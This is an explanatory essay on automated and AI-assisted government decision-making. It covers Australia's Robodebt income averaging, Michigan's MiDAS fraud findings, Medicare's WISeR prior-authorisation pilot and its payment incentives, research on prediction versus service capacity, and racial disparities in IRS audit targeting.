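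The third step, averaging, was the main flaw. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Averaging treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less half of any income above $150, the computer concludes that she should have received $125. It finds an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525, and a 10% penalty brings the bill to almost $6,080. She owes nothing. (The woman and the benefit rates are invented, and all amounts in this account of Robodebt are in Australian dollars.)

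Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, because the computer would have spread the $26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. But many people on benefits have irregular earnings, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) notes, and the law required the department to assess what they actually earned each fortnight.

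The department had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. The predicted savings depended on taking compliance officers out of most cases. Much of their work passed to benefit recipients, who had to find proof of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time that they would need it.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ reports. The proposal that went to the cabinet's spending committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor this advice. It stated that the government would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The committee approved it as one of 51 budget proposals for social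 services. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

The pilot's results also implied that 60% of the planned interventions would rely on averaging and so produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Yet managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and by those measures 2016 went very well. They told the minister about the savings but left out staff concerns. In January 2017 a benefits worker told a journalist that the system was creating incorrect debts. According to a summary of the complaint, officers also could not check the system's results against evidence that people had already sent in.

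The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Social Services official had also engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation. It cleared the four other people it investigated and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. Averaging continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

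Estimates of the expected savings vary. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the original package was meant to save $1.5 billion over five years, while AAP News' *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives $4.7 billion. The larger figure may include later budget updates, which extended the scheme to five more financial years. Both estimates relied on the assumption that unreviewed files would contain large debts, although the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the overpayments. If officers review the most promising files first, the average debt in those files is a poor guide to the debt in the rest.

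The scheme saved an estimated $406 million but cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted these Royal Commission figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net cost was about $565 million, not counting the harm to the people affected. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts.

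The cost to the government has kept growing. It cancelled or refunded about $1.76 billion of debts, including $746 million repaid to about 381,000 people. A first class action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022, and more than half of the recipients got less than $300. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* announced that the government had agreed to pay another $475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of $3,800 each, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government intends to pay them before the end of 2026.

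Including legal and administrative costs, the new settlement comes to $548.5 million, which would roughly double the Royal Commission's net figure to $1.1 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion, but most of that is cancelled and refunded debts, according to the breakdown in The Independent. The government was never entitled to that money, so the scheme did not leave it $2.4 billion worse off.

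The scheme was hard to judge from its budget because the savings appeared from the first year, while the refunds came after 2019 and the largest compensation payment only in 2026. In 2016, spending figures alone would have made it look like a success. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments document the assumptions behind such savings estimates, so that the finance department can test them, and attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process.

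### What Michigan's 93% covers

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports, sent claimants a questionnaire, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer in time. The penalty could be four times the sum in question.

The agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement found that 93% did not hold up. People often cite this figure as how often MiDAS was wrong, but it is not the error rate across all the claims the system handled. It means that 7% of the reviewed fraud flags were right, compared with 25% in the invented fraud example.

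The agency later completed a wider review. Of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The overall error rate was about 70%. Human involvement may have prevented some mistakes, although the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. The state eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

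### A data match that helped families

Matching records between agencies can also improve a service. In 2010 Louisiana began using food stamp records to find uninsured children who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It enrolled more than 10,000 in the first month without asking their parents for a separate application. An evaluation for the federal health department found that this method also lowered administrative costs. Most of the children used medical care, though less of it than other children on Medicaid, so the enrolment figures somewhat overstate the benefit. When the state later required parents to tick a box on the food stamp form first, enrolment fell sharply.

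Louisiana's records suited their purpose. Officials had already checked these families' incomes for food stamps, and the law let the state rely on that finding. The Australian government used annual income totals, which don't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Mistakes also had different consequences. Enrolling a child in error costs the state some money, but the family doesn't receive a bill for a debt it doesn't owe.

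### What happens to the time saved

Government trials of AI assistants have mostly measured how much time staff save, not how agencies use that time. In a trial that the UK's Government Digital Service reported in June 2025, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

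Saving 26 minutes a day frees about 6% of a working day if the estimates are right, but people are not very good at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes together save one working day, but their employer can't cut a post unless it can pool their work. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved was improving productivity. In some observed tasks, staff with Copilot analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately than staff without it. These trials covered general office work, so they are only indirect evidence about deciding cases.

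Two Brazilian cases come closer, because they include measurements of how long files took to process. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two control offices in the government of the Federal District, which includes the capital, Brasília. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checks contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff took a 20-hour course and then used free versions of commercial chatbots to find legal grounds, summarise long documents and draft texts. Colleagues had to review the drafts before the office issued them.

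| | Health department office, 2023 to 2024 | Economic development office, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 17.9 to 14.7 days (−18.2%) | 34 to 17 days (−50%) |
| Cases processed | 1,752 to 1,581 (−10%) | 256 to 336 (+31%) |

The drop in caseload could explain part of the improvement at the health department, since a shorter queue moves faster. Gomes calculates that the office gained enough capacity for 352 extra cases, but counts every day a file spends in the office as a day of work. A file waiting in an inbox uses no staff time, so shorter waits don't necessarily mean less work per case.

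The economic development office provides the stronger evidence. It halved its processing time while handling more files, and its technical reports rose from 66 to 122. But neither office had a comparison group, and Gomes managed both offices, taught the course and signed the report that supplied the health department's figures. New leadership and reorganised workflows also arrived at the same time as the chatbots, and Gomes accepts that the data can't separate the effects of these three changes. A more convincing test would be to train similar offices in random order and compare those that had taken the course with those still waiting for it.

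If the gains are real, they improved service but did not reduce spending. By the end of 2024, the health department's office had no case waiting more than ten days, and it had sent 214 notices recommending corrections that year, up from 28 the year before. Gomes reports no cut in either office's budget and gives only a modelled estimate of what the second office's recommendations might save. No one outside the offices compared the quality of the documents before and after.

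### Better predictions or more places

A cheap, accurate tool may still be the wrong thing to buy. Levy and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that algorithms turn questions about what people owe one another into questions about matching needs to resources. An agency that focuses on choosing the right 500 people to help may stop asking whether it could afford to help 1,000.

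This choice can be put in mathematical terms, as Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, does. Each person has recorded features x and would gain some benefit w from help, such as tutoring. The agency can help at most a share α of the population. It looks for a rule π, equal to 1 for the people it helps and 0 for everyone else, that solves

maximise E[w · π(x)], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

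The best rule is to predict each person's benefit and help those with the highest predictions. The agency can then do better in two ways, by improving the predictions or by raising α. Perdomo compares them with the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from slightly more capacity / gain from slightly better prediction

If the benefits follow a simple linear model with a normal distribution, the ratio equals γ/α, where γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the predictions explain and α is the share of people the program can serve. In a hypothetical example, a school district has tutoring places for 5% of its pupils and a model that explains 16% of the variation, so γ is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8. The district should pay for more places unless expanding capacity costs more than eight times as much as a comparable improvement in the model. If most pupils would gain something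 from tutoring, it makes sense to tutor more of them rather than work hard to identify those who would gain most.

Perdomo limits this result to interventions that help most of the people who receive them, so it doesn't apply to fraud investigations. An agency that used the same tool to open more files would have to investigate less suspicious claims, and a larger share of the people it investigated would be honest.

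Many agencies are less interested in the total benefit than in reaching the people in the greatest need. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapt the comparison to that goal. Let Y be a measure of how well off a person is, and let Ŷ be the prediction of it. The agency wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can screen a share α, so it screens the people with the lowest predictions. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it finds:

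V = Pr[Ŷ is in the lowest α of predictions | Y is in the lowest β of outcomes]

They tested this on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They tried to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year, which is how Germany defines long-term unemployment and which happened in roughly 15% of cases. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for predictions of this kind. The last column of the table applies their results to an imaginary office with 10,000 jobseekers, 1,500 of whom will become long-term unemployed.

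| Share of jobseekers screened | Share of long-term unemployed found | Number found out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 420 |
| 25% | 56% | 840 |
| About 40% | 75% | About 1,125 |

The model is clearly better than random screening, which would find only 25% of the long-term unemployed if the office screened 25% of jobseekers. But to find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office has to screen far more people than the 15% it is looking for. Increasing the share of jobseekers screened by ten percentage points found more of them than a ten-point increase in the share of variation the model explained, even when the office could already screen somewhat more than 15%.

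Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that better predictions help most when an agency has almost none, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity for everyone in need. Most real systems are in between, so a complex model may not be worth its price. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the worst-off than the complex model, and a caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker.

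The comparison leaves out costs, so an agency has to add them itself. In the imaginary office, adding ten percentage points of capacity means conducting 1,000 more interviews a year and paying the salaries for them every year. But the office may be unable to buy a ten-point improvement in prediction at any price if its records don't contain the information that would explain who finds work. The measure also counts the people an agency finds, and finding them is worthwhile only if the agency then has something useful to offer them.

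Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that screening people who turn out not to need help does no harm. If the imaginary office screens 4,000 people to find 1,125 who need help, 72% of those it selects are false positives, nearly the same proportion as in the invented fraud example. These mistakes mostly waste advisers' time if the selected jobseekers are only offered extra advice. But if the interview is compulsory and people can lose their benefits for missing it, the office also has to count the harm to them.

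## A test case: paying contractors from the savings in US Medicare

The US government is testing what happens when contractors earn a share of the money they save Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide more services than patients need. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, wants to cut this waste. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit, or with risks that outweigh the benefit.

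Many private insurers control such spending through prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before providing it. Traditional Medicare has rarely done this. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care required prior authorisation, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

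The WISeR pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. In each state, one private company handles the requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect 6.4 million people, though far fewer will ever need one of the treatments on the list. EFF is suing CMS for records about the pilot.

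### From request to appeal

A request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, using AI or other software. It may approve a request without any human involvement.
3. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case first.
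4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and send in a claim. The regional contractor will refuse to pay, and the doctor or patient can then appeal.

A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Few claims used to get such a review.

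Because of the third step, software acting alone can make Medicare pay for too much but can't refuse a treatment. However, the clinician who confirms a refusal works with the company that profits from it. The fifth step is also a weak safeguard, because an appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. Someone has to go ahead without knowing who will get the bill. A patient who can't take that risk goes without the treatment and has nothing to appeal.

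Published counts of covered procedures range from 11 to 41, mostly because people count at different levels of detail. CMS's request for applications listed 11 categories, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, neck fusion and skin substitutes for wounds. One category contains five kinds of nerve stimulator, and counting these separately gives 15 services. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that CMS postponed two of them in April 2026, deep brain stimulation and an operation for spinal stenosis. That leaves 13, EFF's figure. The 17 in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization* dates from before the launch, when CMS could still change the list. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) gives 41, presumably by counting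 variants of the same procedure separately.

### How the companies earn money

A company earns money when it refuses a request and Medicare never pays for the treatment. For each such request, CMS takes the average value of claims for that service in the region over the previous 12 months, including other services that doctors usually bill with it. It then applies a formula:

payment = share × average claim × (1 − earlier denial rate) × quality adjustment

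The share can be as high as 20%, according to EFF. The earlier denial rate is the proportion of these claims that regional contractors already refused as medically unnecessary, since the company shouldn't get credit for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. With a share of 20%, an average claim of $1,000, an earlier denial rate of 3% and no quality deduction, the company gets $194. (The claim value is invented.)

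Several rules limit what a company can earn. CMS pays it only once for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days, so it can't profit from refusing the same request repeatedly. If the doctor resubmits the request, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and if an appeal succeeds, CMS takes the money back. CMS also reduces a company's pay if it scores badly on quality, which includes speed, accuracy in audits, and the experience of doctors and patients. But EFF found in a CMS guide for the companies that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

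GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision that four senators requested, compares how CMS pays the WISeR companies and its regional contractors. The regional contractors receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, while the WISeR companies' pay is "calculated from requests that did not result in a paid claim". GAO also found that the pilot effectively transfers decisions on these claims to the companies, because the regional contractors have to follow the companies' conclusions. It found that the new arrangement could change which claims Medicare pays, but did not find that the companies were refusing necessary care.

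CMS describes the same payments as a reward for preventing unnecessary care. The two descriptions match only if every refusal that stands is correct. If a patient needed the injection but the doctor gave up after the first refusal, the formula counts its cost as a saving. But a company earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request an unnecessary treatment because the request would be reviewed, although this saves Medicare just as much.

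### When a doubtful denial pays

Suppose a company earns $200 for each lasting denial, and denying a request costs it $40 more than approving it, mostly for the clinician's time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It receives a request for a back injection, and the records leave some doubt about whether the patient meets the coverage rules. If the company approves the request, it earns nothing. If it denies the request, its expected gain is

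gain = 200 × (1 − r) − 40

where r is the chance that someone gets the denial reversed. That chance depends on how often doctors and patients contest such denials as well as on how often they win. Suppose they win 80% of the time, so that most of these denials are wrong.

| Share of denials contested | Share reversed | Company's gain per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $144 |
| 50% | 40% | $80 |
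| 100% | 80% | $0 |

The company gains from these denials unless everyone contests them. Taking back the payment is a weak deterrent because the company ends up only $40 worse off when it loses an appeal than if it had approved the request. A fine for each reversed denial would be a stronger deterrent, but if only 8% of denials are reversed, the fine would have to exceed $1,800 to make doubtful denials unprofitable.

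The quality adjustment differs because it applies to all of the company's pay. Suppose the company also makes 5,000 sound denials, worth $1 million, and that a poor quality score cuts its total pay by 10%. If 400 doubtful denials are enough to cause that cut, and 8% of them are reversed, the company loses about $50,000 by making them. But with 1,600 it gains about $100,000, because the deduction can't exceed 10%. A percentage cap therefore deters small amounts of over-denial better than large amounts. CMS could also withhold payment or end the company's participation, which may worry a company more than a lower score.

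This shows the companies' incentives but doesn't establish how they have acted. The doctors who complain about refusals also have a financial interest, because they are paid for the treatments.

### Fewer treatments

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a collection of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. They compared traditional Medicare patients' monthly use of the targeted services in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

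As a check, they looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. If these had fallen just as much, something other than the pilot would probably have caused the decline. The table combines their estimates with the raw changes that Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, took from the *JAMA* article.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect |
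|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | About −20% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | Not significant |

The pilot very probably reduced treatment, but the size of the effect is less certain. Much of the estimate for injections comes from the 14% rise elsewhere, so it relies on the assumption that injections would have risen similarly in the pilot states. The trend in use of the comparison services was also slightly weaker in the pilot states than elsewhere. That difference could be chance, or it could mean that something other than the pilot caused a small part of the fall in targeted services.

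The effect on injections also shrank quickly, from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three. The effect on the other services fell from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the companies want to see in a request, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. Barnett, a physician, warns that prior authorisation could create extra work with "relatively little change in who gets care".

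The study doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, because it doesn't report whether patients who didn't get an injection recovered without it, had surgery instead, or stayed in pain. CMS says it may monitor outcomes such as new prescriptions for pain medication, emergency visits and deaths, but learning much from them will take longer than six months.

A fall in treatments also doesn't show how much Medicare saves. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF, a health policy research organisation, expected the pilot to have a modest impact in its first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that spending has grown largely because of rising prices, which prior authorisation doesn't directly affect. CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at about the same time,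 so any fall in spending on them will be hard to attribute to the pilot.

### Backlogs, denials and warnings

Most of what we know about how the companies handle requests comes from records EFF obtained through its lawsuit. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but they missed that limit for a significant number of requests in the first few months. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

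CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *Newsweek* article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company | State | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
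| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a short start-up period and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

The total number of denials is not settled. According to EFF, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and two companies together denied over 20,000. But *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites the same release of records and puts the denials by two companies at 5,944.

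AASM, an association for sleep medicine, reports that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. These figures come from a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cites in its lawsuit. An approval rate lower than Medicare Advantage's isn't surprising, because CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing. The rise from 62% to 84% is more worrying, because it means more than half of the requests that failed at first were later approved. Some of the patients affected probably waited longer for treatment that Medicare ended up covering.

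Even when treatment is approved, patients can face delay and extra travel. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. On one trip in 2026, he learned that he now needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later. He spent ten hours on the road for one injection. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form, and he hasn't gone.

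In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hospitals have a financial interest in fewer reviews, and 16 hospitals in one state may not be typical. Still, their account is consistent with CMS's own complaints about the companies.

CMS defends the pilot by saying that it doesn't change what Medicare covers, that clinicians make every decision to refuse, and that companies lose money for inappropriate denials. It also chose mostly non-urgent services, to limit the harm from delays. In answers to common questions, reposted by Warren County, New Jersey, CMS adds that doctors with a good record may later get an exemption from full review. This would spare reliable doctors some paperwork and let the companies concentrate on riskier requests. CMS's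 letters also count in its favour, because they show that it noticed several problems within weeks. But a warning about late letters doesn't help patients who have already waited, and the safeguard against wrong denials still depends heavily on people contesting them.

### How much is due to AI

The pilot introduced prior authorisation, AI-assisted review and paying contractors from the savings at the same time. Neprash and Barnett compared states that have all three for these services with states that have none, so they can't tell which one reduced treatment.

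Prior authorisation could account for much of the fall even without AI. Medicare's regional contractors already ran it for a few hospital outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections. CMS reports that Medicare spending on five of these services dropped by about 31%, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and that prior authorisation contributed to the drop. These totals have no comparison group, so other changes may also have contributed.

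The evaluation of an earlier scheme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips also gives some reassurance about safety. It found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare refused some patients' requests. But delaying a back injection is more likely to leave a patient in pain than to put them in hospital, so those measures would miss most of the harm.

Many of the delays had little to do with the quality of the AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits in March. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which the regional contractor generates once there is a decision. If Innovaccer followed its plan, at least some patients were waiting for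 automatic approvals.

AI might shorten the delays that prior authorisation causes. CMS cites a trial in which a Massachusetts insurer processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. But cheaper reviews may also lead to more of them. CMS selected services that cost more than the review itself, so more services will pass that test if AI makes reviews cheaper. EFF found a planning document from June 2025 that lists more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, as possible additions in later years.

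It is still unknown whether the AI gets medical questions wrong. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy and bias, but none appear in EFF's list of the records released so far. CMS could learn more by varying one feature of the program at a time. For example, it could pay the companies a flat fee per review in some states and a share of the savings in others, then have independent clinicians check a random sample of denials from both groups. If the companies paid a share of the savings made more wrong denials with the same software, the payment rule would be the likely cause.

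### Congress and the pilot's future

GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The decision gave opponents a way to force a vote on repeal, although it did not stop the pilot. Democrats introduced repeal resolutions in both chambers, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up the repeal.

Opposition has been bipartisan. On 9 June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to end the pilot through a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar scheme in traditional Medicare (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut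 off the money. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

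## Accurate targeting against equal treatment

CMS listed the services that the WISeR companies would review, choosing those it thought doctors overused. An agency that uses a model to pick people for a check makes a similar choice when it decides what the model should predict. This seemingly technical choice can determine which groups the agency checks most.

### From a policy goal to a number

An agency cannot train a model on a goal like "make people pay the tax they owe". *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes how an agency gets from such a goal to decisions about cases. The agency chooses an outcome that its records contain, trains a model to predict that outcome from past cases, and adopts a rule for acting on the predictions, such as checking the thousand cases with the highest scores.

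Suppose a tax agency has time to audit one of two returns. Return A claims a tax credit for a child who may have lived elsewhere. There is a 60% chance of an error, which would be worth $4,000, all of it overclaimed credit. Return B comes from a plumber who may have hidden some income. The chance of an error is 30%, but it would be worth $20,000, of which $2,000 is overclaimed credit. (Both returns are invented.)

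| What the model predicts | Return A | Return B | Audited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error | 60% | 30% | A |
| Expected overclaimed credit | $2,400 | $600 | A |
| Expected unpaid tax of all kinds | $2,400 | $6,000 | B |

All three predictions can be perfectly accurate and still rank the returns differently. If returns like A come more often from one racial group, the agency's choice of prediction affects how often it audits that group, even though race is not an input to the model.

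*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the main algorithm the IRS, the US tax authority, used to select audits has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported, as in the first row. The paper found that predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead would shift audits towards people with higher incomes and bring in more revenue.

### How often the IRS audits Black taxpayers

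*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers had to estimate that as well.

They did this from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

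P(Black | clues) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability that a taxpayer is Black is the product for Black people divided by the sum of that product and the same product for non-Black people. For example, if 12% of taxpayers are Black, the odds start at 12 to 88. If, using invented ratios, the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood four times, the odds rise 24-fold to 288 to 88, a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is not quite true, but using neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

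The range of 2.9 to 4.7 comes from two ways of using these probabilities. The first counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line to audit rates by probability and compares the line's values at 100% and 0%, which gives a ratio of 4.7.

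The first method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second overstates it if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more. Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina's voter rolls, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true ratio should be between the two estimates. They found comparable gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and the IRS has since said that its own work confirms the general findings.

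Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other taxpayers. But this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown by Elzayn and colleagues. About 70% comes from differences in audit rates between Black claimants and other claimants, although that share ranges from 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

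Officials probably did not cause this disparity by singling out Black claimants, because software selects most EITC audits and does not use race as an input. Larger amounts of unpaid tax cannot fully explain it either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants at every level of unpaid tax.

### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

The IRS also audits a small random sample of returns almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to work out whom the agency would have chosen under different rules. Random selection matters because ordinary audits provide no data on the people the IRS did not audit.

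The number of audits stayed at 1.45% of EITC claimants, and only the rule for choosing whom to audit changed. The table uses the first, more cautious method of estimating the gap. The "perfect" rules rely on what the research audits found, which no agency could know in advance.

| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average unpaid tax found |
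|---|---|---|---|
| What the IRS did in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Perfect knowledge of unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits comes close to what the IRS did. A model that predicts all unpaid tax reverses the gap and finds considerably more money per audit. The gap depends on which kinds of unpaid tax the model counts, but Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that it depended on whether a model predicted the size of an overclaim or just the chance of one.

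The reason is that different groups tend to make different mistakes. Audits found that about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns included a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure partly explains this difference, since the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. But the largest amounts of hidden business income belonged disproportionately to non-Black claimants. Some had earned too much to qualify for the credit but reported so little that they seemed eligible.

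Prediction errors add to the gap. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points instead of nearly 2. The IRS relies partly on birth records to check who a child's parents are, and those records more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer claiming the child is Black. A better model could therefore narrow the gap even if its target stayed the same.

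Targeting all unpaid tax also produces unequal audit rates. The prediction model would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, compared with about twice as often under perfect knowledge. One could defend the twofold gap because it reflects who owes the most, but that would justify only part of the model's fourfold gap.

### Why the cheap audits are so attractive

In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its EITC audits by post. In these audits it writes to taxpayers to ask for proof, for example that a child lived with them. Postal audits take little time, and according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024), examiners need less training for them than for auditing wealthy people or complex companies.

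Elzayn and colleagues estimate that examining an EITC return costs $23 on average, or $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Switching the target to all unpaid tax would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%, and the audits would cost almost ten times as much. The extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost.

But the IRS can't hire examiners whenever an audit would pay for itself. With a fixed staff, one business audit takes the place of about 16 simple ones, which together may well find more unpaid tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* warns that a narrow focus on return on investment can therefore undermine fairness between income groups. The IRS's cost figures also leave out the taxpayer's costs. In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the agency holds the refund until the audit ends.

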